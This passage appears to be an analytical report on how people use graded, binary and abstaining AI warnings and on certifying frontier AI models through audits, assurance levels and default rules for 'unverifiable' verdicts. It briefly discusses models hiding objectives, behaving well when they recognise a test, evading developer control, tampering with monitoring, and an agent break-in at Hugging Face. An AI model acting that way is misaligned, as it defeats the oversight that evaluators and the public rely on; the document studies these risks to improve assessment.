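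The result would be different if a missed fault cost ten times as much as a needless repair. Then *p\** would be about 9%, and the best strategy with four levels would be to repair everything except the containers with a green light, which would cost as much as 49 needless repairs. With the stricter binary alarm, the best strategy would be to repair all 100 containers, at the cost of 70 needless repairs, because too many faulty containers don't set off the alarm. Grades are therefore most useful when the designer doesn't know the reader's costs, or when readers with different costs share one report. For example, a hospital and a games company might use the same AI model, and the hospital would want to act on a much weaker sign of drift.

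All these plant experiments used small groups, mostly of students, and a fault rate of about 30%. They show that people can adjust their responses to different levels of warning, but also that a badly placed binary threshold can make graded warnings look better than they are.

### What do people need to know about the tool?

A tool can also give likelihood information by telling people how accurate its warnings are. Du, Huang and Yang (2019) report in *Not all information is equal* that earlier studies of this approach had mixed results. Some found that people trusted the tool more appropriately and performed better. Others found little benefit. For example, rings on a simulated sonar display showed how likely a target was but did not help people tell targets from noise.

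Du and colleagues suspected that the type of information mattered, so they tested three types on 60 university students. The students steered a simulated swarm of drones with a joystick while looking for people in the drones' photographs, helped by a binary detector. They could see only one display at a time, so checking the photographs interrupted the steering. Each student did 50 trials with a weaker detector and 50 with a stronger one.

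The alarms worked the same way for everyone, but each group received different figures about their accuracy. One group learned the detector's overall accuracy, which was 74% for the weaker one. Another learned its predictive values, meaning that it was right 54% of the time when it raised an alarm and 92% of the time when it didn't. The third learned its sensitivity and specificity, which were 87% and 69%.

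| Information given | Silences left unchecked (weaker / stronger detector) | Total score out of 15 (weaker / stronger detector) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 84% / 91% | 10.97 / 12.22 |
| Overall accuracy | 47% / 80% | 10.58 / 12.15 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 38% / 60% | 9.93 / 11.38 |

The students who learned the sensitivity and specificity checked the photographs most often when the detector was silent, and they had the lowest total scores. All three groups detected threats about equally well, so the difference in scores came from steering. To interpret the detector's silence, the lowest-scoring group needed to know how common threats were, which the researchers hadn't told them.

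Du and colleagues argue that the ideal share of silences to leave unchecked equals the share that are right, so a student should check 8% of silences if 92% are right. This standard is questionable because a student can't tell which 8% are wrong, and checking a random 8% would find very few of the missed threats. It would be better to check all the silences or none, depending on how bad a missed threat is compared with an unnecessary check. Total scores are therefore a better test of whether predictive values help than closeness to 92%. By total score, overall accuracy, a single number, worked almost as well as predictive values.

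The bank could find a drift verdict easier to act on if the supplier reported the chance that the verdict is right instead of the test's sensitivity and specificity. But the supplier can't give every customer the same figure, because that chance depends on how common drift is among the models each customer uses.

### When graded advice makes people worse

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, found that graded advice can work less well than binary advice when the tool is very accurate. Eighteen graduate students looked for knives, guns and other forbidden items in X-ray images of bags, 30% of which contained one. Each student judged 100 images with binary advice ("Danger" or "Safe") and 100 with four-level advice, which added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for cases where the tool was less confident. The tool was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, with six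 students at each accuracy level.

Zhou measured how well the students told dangerous bags from harmless ones with

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

*H* is the share of dangerous bags a person flags, *F* is the share of harmless bags they flag, and *z* converts each share to a position on a bell curve. Guessing gives a *d′* of 0. The 90% tool flagged 90% of dangerous bags and 10% of harmless ones, so its *d′* is 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56. Psychologists call *d′* "sensitivity", but unlike sensitivity in medicine, it accounts for false alarms.

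With binary advice, students did better than the tool alone at every level of tool accuracy, and their sensitivity (*d′*) rose from about 1.8 to 2.4 to 2.8 as the tool improved. With four-level advice, their *d′* peaked when the tool was right 80% of the time. When it was right 90% of the time, their *d′* was 1.87, below the 2.56 they could have reached by copying the tool.

The evidence for this is limited. The difference between binary and four-level advice at 90% was statistically significant but came from only six people. The rise and fall under four-level advice was not significant, so it may be due to chance. Zhou also excluded a student for being less accurate than the tool, which is odd in a study of whether people can make a good tool worse. Zhou doesn't explain why two more of the 21 recruits are missing from the results.

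If the effect is real, it must come from how the students used the advice, because the four-level labels contained all the information in the binary ones. A student could have read "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe". Zhou suggests that the doubtful labels caused stress and confusion, but did not measure either. At 90%, only 16 of every 100 images had a doubtful label. A student who guessed on all 16 and followed the tool on the rest would have had a *d′* of about 2.4. The students had a *d′* of 1.87, which suggests that they also overruled the tool on many images where it was confident. Seeing that the tool had doubts about some images may have made them trust it less on the others.

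There is a theoretical reason not to expect much from grading when people can judge each case themselves. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best *d′* that a person and a binary tool can reach together. A close approximation is

$$d'_{\text{team}} \approx \sqrt{d_H'^2 + d_A'^2 - 0.3\,d'_H d'_A}$$

where *d′*<sub>H</sub> is the person's own score and *d′*<sub>A</sub> is the tool's. If the tool passed on all its information in unlimited grades, the last term would disappear. When the person and the tool each score 1, the best team score is about 1.3 with binary advice and 1.41 with unlimited grades. These figures assume that the two judge from independent information and that the person gives the tool exactly the right weight. Someone who gives a very accurate tool too little weight can bring the team's score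 below the tool's own, as Zhou's students may have done.

Grades can matter more to someone who has no other information. The plant operators who couldn't check had none, and a third level could prevent 12 of their 30 errors. The bank is in between, because it can see customers' complaints and its own logs but can't easily measure the model's behaviour without the tool.

### How experts respond to wrong AI advice

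The participants in the alarm experiments were mostly students, and the tools were simple simulations. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology experts with a working AI system. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with the AI's estimate on the screen.

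The AI made the experts more accurate on average. Their typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with a ten-second countdown. But pathologists often have to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour for a DNA test, for which the researchers used a cut-off of 25%. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted assessments, an expert followed the AI from the right side of this cut-off to the wrong side. The AI's advice corrected such an error in only 29.

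The 38 cases are 7% of all the assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the risk when the AI is wrong must be higher than 7%. But no group of experts made both estimates without AI, so some of the 38 changes may be ordinary variation between two attempts at a difficult task. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it raised their average size from 19.4 to 27.8 points.

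In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55. Experts with more years of experience relied on the AI less. They still gave some weight to its poor estimates, but less than to its good ones.

In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, the AI displayed an estimate for every image, although its cell counts contained substantial errors for about half of them. If it could have identified those images, it could have marked its estimates as uncertain or given none. The study did not compare graded with binary advice.

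### A grade is different from an abstention

A graded warning indicates how likely a danger is, whereas "unverifiable" means the tool has no usable evidence about it. The likelihood-alarm experiments tested graded warnings, so they can't show that adding "unverifiable" to match and drift would improve decisions.

If a report lists match, unverifiable and drift in that order, or colours them green, amber and red, a bank manager could reasonably take "unverifiable" to mean a small amount of drift. Doctors tend to treat some borderline test results as positive, which suggests that this is a real risk.

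A reader can decide whether to act by comparing a grade with the threshold *p\**. If the tool abstains, the reader has only what they knew before the test and anything they can infer from the abstention.

In the plant experiments, a warning from the three-level alarm was almost no evidence that a container was faulty, although the researchers did not present it that way. Faulty containers got a warning about 50% of the time and intact ones about 53% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.95. A container with a warning had a 29% chance of being faulty, compared with 30% for a randomly chosen container.

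When participants could check these containers, they checked nearly all of them, which was sensible given their lack of information. When they couldn't check, they repaired 31%, although they would have lost fewer points by repairing none. Without a good basis for choosing, they made repairs about as often as faults occurred. But the warning described the product as "possibly" faulty, so this is at best indirect evidence of how people would respond to a tool that openly reports a lack of evidence.

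### What people do when an AI gives no answer

Researchers have tested abstention more directly with selective prediction, in which an AI withholds its answer in some cases and leaves them to a person. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) tested what to show people in those cases, using real data from wildlife conservation. People were significantly more accurate when they knew the AI had deferred to them but did not see its prediction.

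This makes sense given how strongly the pathologists' estimates moved towards the AI's figure. A number that the tool rates as unreliable can still influence the person who sees it. But the people in the conservation study could examine the data themselves, which readers of an evaluation report often can't do. Hiding an unreliable measurement from those readers would remove information they couldn't get elsewhere.

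Abstention can also change which errors people make. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which clinicians judged written patient cases and were randomly assigned to AI predictions with or without selective withholding. Each case involved several predictions, so the AI could show some and withhold others. Withholding partly offset the harm that inaccurate predictions did to treatment decisions, but it also increased false negatives. Some clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, especially when they could see other predictions beside it.

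This is the most relevant experiment for a three-way verdict because it tested professionals on the cases where the tool gave no answer. Its result is a reason for caution about using abstention as a safety measure. If the bank's staff saw drift verdicts for some behaviours and "unverifiable" for others, they might investigate only the first group. They could then make fewer errors overall but miss more problems.

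The public can also misread an AI's uncertainty. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested how ChatGPT's fact-checks affected readers' belief in news headlines. In the few cases where ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, people believed it about 9% more than a control group did, according to Indiana Public Media's *Think you’re immune to the influence of Artificial Intelligence*. When ChatGPT wrongly judged a true headline to be false, belief in it fell by almost 13%.

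Readers who became more confident in a headline marked "unsure" may have been rational. ChatGPT usually recognised false headlines, so a headline it was unsure about was more likely to be true than one picked at random. A reader who knew this would have been right to become more confident, even though doing so made them less accurate on the few false headlines marked "unsure".

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) made an AI abstain at random to separate the experience of abstention from any evidence that the abstentions provide. Their analysis covers 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. The AI gave one group advice on every decision, but showed the second group "No advice available" on two of the eight. The researchers had told the second group that the AI would advise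 when its input was likely to help.

They then measured how often people changed their answer to match the AI's advice in the last two decisions, where both groups received advice:

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Did not | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The abstentions made self-rated experts more receptive to later advice than self-rated experts who had received advice every time. Other participants were slightly less receptive after abstentions, but this difference could be due to chance. The effect depended on how expert people thought they were, and their actual accuracy did not predict it.

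Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' response to the effort of evaluating advice, because experts who saw abstentions reported a lower mental burden. Their analysis suggests this explains only a small part of the result, since the lower burden accounted for an increase of only about 2.3 percentage points. When the AI abstained for one group, it recommended an alternative to the other group, even to people who had already chosen a good option. Some experts may have lost patience with these unnecessary suggestions, although the researchers found no sign that the amount of disagreement explained the result.

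This is modest evidence that confident customers would keep listening to a checking tool that sometimes reported "unverifiable". The experiment can't show whether they would handle the unverifiable cases well, because it measured only what people did with later advice. That advice was always good, so the experiment also can't show whether abstentions make people too willing to accept bad advice.

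*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports several studies in which people could decline to answer. They declined much less often when they had AI advice, even when the advice was wrong. Offering money for accuracy made people somewhat more willing to decline and more likely to overrule the AI, but they still declined less often than people without AI advice. If a bank's evaluation tool had to choose between match and drift every time, staff who would otherwise have admitted that they didn't know whether the model had changed might accept the tool's answer.

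## What is the case for certifying AI systems as safe?

Supporters of certification argue that an expert should judge once, on everyone's behalf, whether an AI system is good enough. A verdict of match, drift or unverifiable leaves that judgment to each organization considering the system, such as a bank deciding whether to use a model.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make this case in the most detail in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want independent auditors with deep access to confidential information to verify the leading developers' safety and security claims, and to check the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI or certify products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions.

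### Why people want a pass

Buyers save money by sharing an assessment. If 1,000 businesses each commissioned the cheapest kind of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, at $300,000 or more, they would spend at least $300 million to learn much the same thing. Sharing one audit would cost each of them at least $300. Most businesses also couldn't do the work themselves, because they lack the expertise and developers won't show them the evidence. Some of that evidence should stay secret, so outsiders may have to rely on a conclusion from somebody who has seen it.

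Some insurers exclude harm caused by AI from their policies because the risks are new, potentially catastrophic and poorly understood. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits would give insurers standard data for setting prices, and that insurers could then offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models.

In court, a company may have to show that it took reasonable care when it deployed a model, but nobody has settled what reasonable care means for advanced AI. A recognised audit would give the company evidence of what it knew at the time. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, notes in *Liability Rules and Standards* that such evidence can help people who bring claims as well as developers who defend themselves. NTIA's *Market Development* adds that certification could be the basis for any protection from liability that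 legislators create. Brundage and colleagues warn that broad protection in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

Regulators can use certification to keep a product off the market when evidence is missing. The United States began requiring approval of medicines before sale after a 1937 drug disaster killed more than 100 people. A company that cannot produce enough evidence for approval cannot sell the drug. AI developers face no such rule, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 even though Apollo had declined to give a formal assessment. If the law had required a pass from Apollo, the lack of evidence would have stopped the release. This argument supports requiring a verdict before release more than it supports certifying safety, because a regulator could just as well require a match with a published standard.

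A fixed standard also gives developers a target to build to. The safety mark of Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation, appears on 22 billion products a year. Without a visible standard, a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one while spending less on safety work. NTIA cites ENERGY STAR, a label for energy-efficient products, and LEED, which certifies green buildings. Both help buyers make informed choices, and LEED's four levels show that a certificate doesn't have to be a single pass mark.

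Finally, people may ignore an assessor who never says "pass". The closest evidence is that some sustainability labels had little impact because users didn't recognise them, according to *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a post by the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. That shows that users need to recognise a label, but not that the label has to be a pass. The UK's AI Security Institute refuses to certify models, and Anthropic still included the institute's results in the system card for Mythos 5.2.

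### What a certificate usually means

Most certificates state that a product conforms to a standard, not that it will never hurt anyone. To put the CE mark on a product sold in the European Union, a manufacturer declares that the product meets the relevant safety rules, keeps technical documents to support the declaration, and accepts legal responsibility if the product proves unsafe. For high-risk products, an accredited outside body also reviews the design and runs tests.

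In this sense, a certificate is a match verdict whose reference is a standard that somebody has judged good enough. It avoids one weakness of comparing a model with its developer's own claims, which may describe a bad model. Whether an assessor can defend a pass depends on the standard. If it set a limit on a common harm, such as harmful answers to one in 100 requests of a defined kind, a few hundred independent trials with no harmful answers could be enough.

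Certification has also failed. The US aviation regulator delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the parts of its own 737 MAX. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Among the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, 39% said in internal surveys that they perceived undue pressure from management, and 29% said they feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Brundage and colleagues conclude that certifiers have to be independent. They also point out that commercial aviation is much safer than other transport, so the crashes are a poor argument against certification in general.

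AI is harder to certify than aircraft or food because the science is much younger. Modern food safety draws on more than a century of research, and milk doesn't behave differently in a laboratory, as an AI system might. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet produced generally accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing the most advanced AI.

### What is on offer in late 2026

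The White House accord is the closest to taking effect. Six companies have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, but Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have until January 31 to set minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls, so they could hire an auditor a month before there is a standard to audit against.

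Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the accord asks outside assessors to judge whether a developer's internal controls work. A favourable conclusion would therefore apply to the controls and would not establish that the model is safe. If each company sets its own standards, two favourable reports could also mean different things.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, comes much closer to certifying safety. It would apply to developers of the largest models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Twice a year, a licensed independent verification organisation would assess whether each developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Catastrophic means a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more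 than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The assessment would cover three categories:

- help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The draft defines mitigation as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would therefore have to forecast benefits as well as harms, and a very useful model could pass with a higher risk than a less useful one. The verdict would also include the decision about whether to accept the risk, which governments normally make. Finally, the verifier would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and tests that find no problems are weakest as evidence about harms that rare.

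Other parts of the draft would make a false pass less likely or shorter-lived. Verifiers would have to describe any limits on their access or their ability to assess the developer. If new information made an earlier favourable finding invalid, they would have seven days to report it. They would lose their licences if models they had verified turned out to fall short. But the draft's list of what a report must contain does not say whether a verifier may decline to reach a finding.

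Congress has not moved quickly. In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as drawn from the larger draft. It would also require independent audits, with duties that vary by developer size, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

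California's SB-53 already requires developers to report on catastrophic risk, and New York and Illinois have similar frameworks. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), California has also passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. The bill covers verifiers rather than models, but a customer who sees the state's name on a report may not notice the difference.

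Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Their cost estimates are very rough:

| Level | Length and cost | Example of a conclusion | What the auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the company hides |
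| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule | Problems in systems they didn't sample; secret training runs |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Records of computing use show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks and secure logs confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

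None of these examples is a claim that a system is safe. The first reports a clean result, and the other three compare the company's conduct with a stated rule or limit. But when Brundage and colleagues describe what an audit report should contain, their example of an overall conclusion is that the auditor agrees with the company that its risk is "currently low". That is a much bigger claim, and they say researchers still need to develop a standard way of combining the evidence for it.

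They recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered the third very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible. At the first level, auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust, so the pass that is feasible today provides the least evidence about whether a developer is dishonest. METR's work with Mythos 5.1, which lasted ten business days and relied primarily on Anthropic's information, would be at the short end of that level.

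A pass would also expire. Each certificate would name the model version, the safety settings and the route by which customers reach the model, and would list the changes that require another review. After such a change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate. Nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count. If every new fingerprint code counted, a certificate for even the most stable OpenAI model name that Ristea and Mavroudis tracked could have lapsed dozens of times in three months. Allowing small changes would require someone to set a tolerance and keep checking the model against it. A certificate that lasts more than a few days therefore depends on regular match verdicts.

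### Who would do the certifying?

Avani Desai, chief executive of the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, objects mainly that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. For example, an evaluator might review controls it helped design, or agree to a scope that leaves out the major risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and outside review of assessors' work. She regards accreditation as one more way to verify that an assessor is competent and impartial.

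Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so it would probably gain customers if these ideas became the norm. Her argument is sound on its own terms, because a report from an incompetent assessor or one with a conflict of interest is worth little. It is less persuasive as a case for certifying AI now, because accreditation can show that an assessor follows good procedures but cannot supply a valid test for a hidden objective. Desai also makes some points that go against her firm's interest, warning that customers may mistake a narrow favourable report for a broader endorsement and that expensive assessments could exclude smaller developers.

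Accreditation also leaves open who chooses and pays the assessor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest entirely on developers' own evaluations or on vendors the developers have selected. Independent assessment is expensive. METR's inquiry into a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used about $400,000 of AI processing, and Stan reports that it ran on credits OpenAI had paid for. METR could hardly have done the work without them, but a sceptic could reasonably ask whether it would get the same help after a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues think making payment independent of the result isn't enough, since an auditor may still hope for more work. They want progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors.

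The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights non-profit, supports outside assessment in principle but doubts that it will be done well. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An employer could complete the required audit with little benefit to job applicants.

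The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds a technical objection. Assessors still find it very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to measure, it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system, and experts disagree about which risks matter most. A standard written today would have to settle these disagreements, and readers would not see them in a pass.

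*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) is a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing laws such as California's SB-53, under which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies check the claims. The report presents this approach as a way to ease a dilemma. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave the public exposed to serious risks. California would gather evidence first and could set firmer requirements later. This is a reason to delay setting a fixed pass mark, but not to rule one out. According to the report, many governments will probably want confidence in a model's safety testing before they allow its release.

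Brundage and colleagues share some of these worries. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that once a measure becomes a target, people optimise for the measure and neglect what it was meant to represent. Because a standard is fixed, developers can game it as well as build to it. Standards also take years to update, while AI can change greatly in months.

### How financial auditors word their conclusions

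Financial auditing is the closest comparison, because auditors examine confidential records and publish a short conclusion on which strangers rely. They check whether a company's accounts follow accounting rules closely enough that any remaining errors are unlikely to change a reader's decisions. An error large enough to do so is called material. Auditors can give four opinions:

| Opinion | What the auditor found | Nearest comparison verdict |
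|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair in all material respects | Match |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for one material problem of limited reach, which may be an error or missing evidence | Match, except for the part named |
| Adverse | Material errors are so widespread that the accounts as a whole are misleading | Drift |
| Disclaimer | So much important evidence is missing that the auditor can form no opinion | Unverifiable |

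A pass in a financial audit is called an unqualified opinion. To give one, the auditor compares the accounts with a reference, the accounting rules, and finds that they agree within a tolerance called materiality. The opinion doesn't cover whether the company is well run or its shares are a good investment, so a company that loses a billion dollars can receive an unqualified opinion if it reports the loss correctly.

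Auditors can also formally report that they reached no conclusion, which is called a disclaimer of opinion, and readers still pay attention to their other opinions. This only partly answers the worry that an assessor who sometimes withholds a pass will lose its audience. Unqualified opinions are common, and a reader can expect one for a healthy company, so the comparison would be weaker for an AI assessor who had to disclaim every major safety question.

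Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, and they cite auditing practice in support. But the international and US standards they refer to treat missing evidence mainly as grounds for a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. An auditor gives an adverse opinion after finding that the accounts are wrong. A developer's refusal is a good reason for suspicion, but the assessor can't learn from it which safeguard has failed.

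Many readers think an audit covers more than it does, a problem accountants call the expectation gap. Brundage and colleagues describe the gap as persistent: the public believes an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but auditors have a more modest job. Researchers usually divide the gap into three parts: readers expect more than any audit could deliver, the standards require too little of auditors, and some auditors fall short of the standards.

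These causes need different remedies. Enron and Wirecard both received unqualified opinions for years before they collapsed in accounting scandals. Brundage and colleagues use them to illustrate the danger of auditors getting most of their revenue from a few large clients. Clearer wording would not have prevented either failure, because the accounts were false and the opinions were wrong. Clearer wording could help only with the first part of the gap, where the auditor is right but the reader concludes too much.

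Financial auditors have had standard wording and decades of experience, yet even after major reforms, readers still think an audit report guarantees more than it does. AI assessors should expect a wider gap, because their readers have less experience with the reports and the assessors have no equivalent of accounting rules. The word "safe" would widen it further, because people ordinarily understand it as a broad guarantee, which no assessor can give. "Match" is less likely to mislead in this way, although a bank manager could still take it to mean that the model is good.

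### Certifying some claims and withholding a verdict on the rest

An assessor could take a middle position by certifying the claims that the evidence supports and withholding a verdict on the others. For the bank's model, the result might look like this:

| Claim | Could an assessor certify it? |
|---|---|
| The model refuses at least 90% of a defined kind of break-in request | Yes, with a large enough test on realistic requests |
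| The bank's service uses the configuration that the assessor tested | Yes, for as long as somebody keeps checking |
| The developer followed its own release rules | Yes, with access to internal records and staff |
| Catastrophic failures happen in fewer than one in ten million conversations | No, because no feasible number of ordinary tests could show it |
| The model has no hidden objective | No, because a model that hid one perfectly would give the same results |

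Desai describes an existing offering like this from the AICPA, a US accountants' body, and the company AIUC. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with AIUC-1, a certificate based on quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

The first three claims would meet many of the needs that motivate certification. The bank would learn whether the model resists the attacks that the bank worries about most. A court could see that the developer had followed recognised procedures. An insurer could price some of the ordinary risks of using the model. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to be most useful for these risks, rather than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier AI.

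A regulator concerned with catastrophes would get much less. The claims without a verdict are the ones it most needs to know about, and it still has to allow the release or forbid it. Under the middle position, the regulator would know that it is deciding without adequate evidence. But the House draft would require the verifier to assess whether safeguards are adequate in every category of catastrophic risk, which puts pressure on the verifier to express more confidence than it has.

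Readers may also overlook the withheld verdicts. In one experiment, clinicians missed more problems when an AI showed some of its predictions and withheld others. Financial auditing standards address a similar danger. Auditors who disclaim an opinion on the accounts as a whole generally cannot add a favourable opinion on particular items in the same report, because it could overshadow or contradict the disclaimer. They can still examine a single item as a separate job.

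Applied strictly to AI, that rule would prevent almost all certification, because no assessor can currently give an opinion on a frontier model's safety as a whole. That would be too strict for the bank, which can use the narrow findings. But the reasoning behind the rule still applies to a badge or a one-word summary, which would show the three passes and omit the two claims that nobody could verify. An assessor who takes the middle position should therefore certify claims rather than the model.

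The other weakness is that developers may choose which claims are assessed. A company that expects to fail on one claim can ask for an assessment of another, and every certificate it receives will still be true. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope lets organisations meet commitments in form but not in substance, and that an audit of a company's best-behaved system may miss a riskier one. If a regulator or a group of large customers fixed the list of claims, the developer could not drop those it expected to fail, and a claim that nobody could verify would stay on the list without a pass.

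## What should a verdict report contain, and what should follow an unverifiable one?

When a test ends in "unverifiable", somebody still has to decide whether to release the system, restrict it or hold it back. If nobody acts, a model already in service stays in service. The verdict is therefore not enough to decide what to do without a rule for who bears the uncertainty. That could be the developer, whose release has to wait, or the people who would be harmed if the system turned out to be dangerous.

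### How low does the probability of danger have to be?

Suppose that releasing a dangerous system costs 100 units, holding back a sound one costs 1, and the two correct decisions cost nothing. If *p* is the probability that the system is dangerous, releasing it has an expected cost of 100*p* and holding it back has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Release is the better choice when

$$100p < 1-p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p < \frac{1}{101}$$

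or just under 1%. In general, the threshold is the cost of holding back a sound system divided by the sum of the two costs, as it was for the plant operators deciding whether to act on an alarm.

An unverifiable verdict with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves *p* where it was. If a bank thought before the test that a model had a 3% chance of being dangerous, it should still think so afterwards. Whether 3% is low enough depends on what the bank wants to do with the model. These costs are invented:

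| Use of the model | Cost of releasing a dangerous system | Cost of holding back a sound one | Release if *p* is below | Decision at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters that staff check | 5 | 1 | 16.7% | Release |
| Answering customers directly | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | Hold |
| Answering customers, to replace a model with a known security fault | 100 | 10 | 9.1% | Release |
| Moving customers' money unsupervised | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% | Hold |

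The same verdict on the same model can therefore justify releasing it in one setting and holding it back in another. The third row is easy to overlook, but holding back a new model means keeping the old one, which may be worse.

Nobody knows *p* exactly, but a decision doesn't always need an exact figure. If the threshold is 1% and the bank's advisers put *p* anywhere from 2% to 10%, they should all oppose letting the model answer customers directly.

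The calculation also depends on whose losses it counts. If a dangerous release would cause losses of 10 units for the developer and 90 for everyone else, a developer that counted only its own losses would release at any probability of danger below 9%. Counting everyone's losses would lower that threshold to 1%. This is the main reason not to let developers choose the rule for their own unverifiable results.

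Suppose that, besides an ordinary release or a hold, the developer could release the system with safeguards that prevent nine-tenths of the harm but cause a loss of 0.1 units if the system is sound. The expected loss is then 10*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), which is lower than for an ordinary release if *p* is above about 0.1%, and lower than for a hold if *p* is below about 8%. At 3%, the expected loss is 3 units for an ordinary release, 0.97 for a hold and 0.4 for a release with safeguards. Releasing with safeguards is therefore the best option over a wide range of probabilities, provided that the safeguards work that well. If they prevented only half the harm, a hold would be better at 3%.

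### Four default rules

A default rule says what happens after an unverifiable verdict unless somebody produces better evidence. There are four obvious candidates:

| Default rule | Who bears the uncertainty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Treat as a fail | The developer and would-be users | Can hold back a sound system forever |
| Treat as a pass | People whom the system might harm | Rewards weak tests and withheld evidence |
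| Restrict and retest | Both, for a limited time | Wastes time if no retest could give an answer |
| Refer to a named person | Depends on the person's decision | The person may have an interest in the result |

Treating an unverifiable result as a pass is defensible when any harm would be small and easy to reverse, as with the letters that staff check. Treating it as a fail makes more sense when the harm could be severe and the developer could supply the missing evidence.

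Restricting and retesting the model is worthwhile only if the bank can learn something from the next test. At a 3% chance of danger, holding the model back indefinitely has an expected loss of 0.97 units. If the bank could find out for certain whether the model was dangerous by accepting a delay that loses 0.1 units, it should wait. But if the model recognises the test and behaves well regardless of its real tendencies, the bank loses the same 0.1 units and learns nothing.

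The default response to an unverifiable verdict should therefore depend on the reason for it. If the sample was too small, the model should be restricted and retested. The same applies if the test was broken, with a deadline for repairing it. If the developer refused access, the result should count as a fail until access is granted. If no available test could settle the claim, as with a perfectly hidden objective, a named person has to decide and give reasons rather than wait for a test result.

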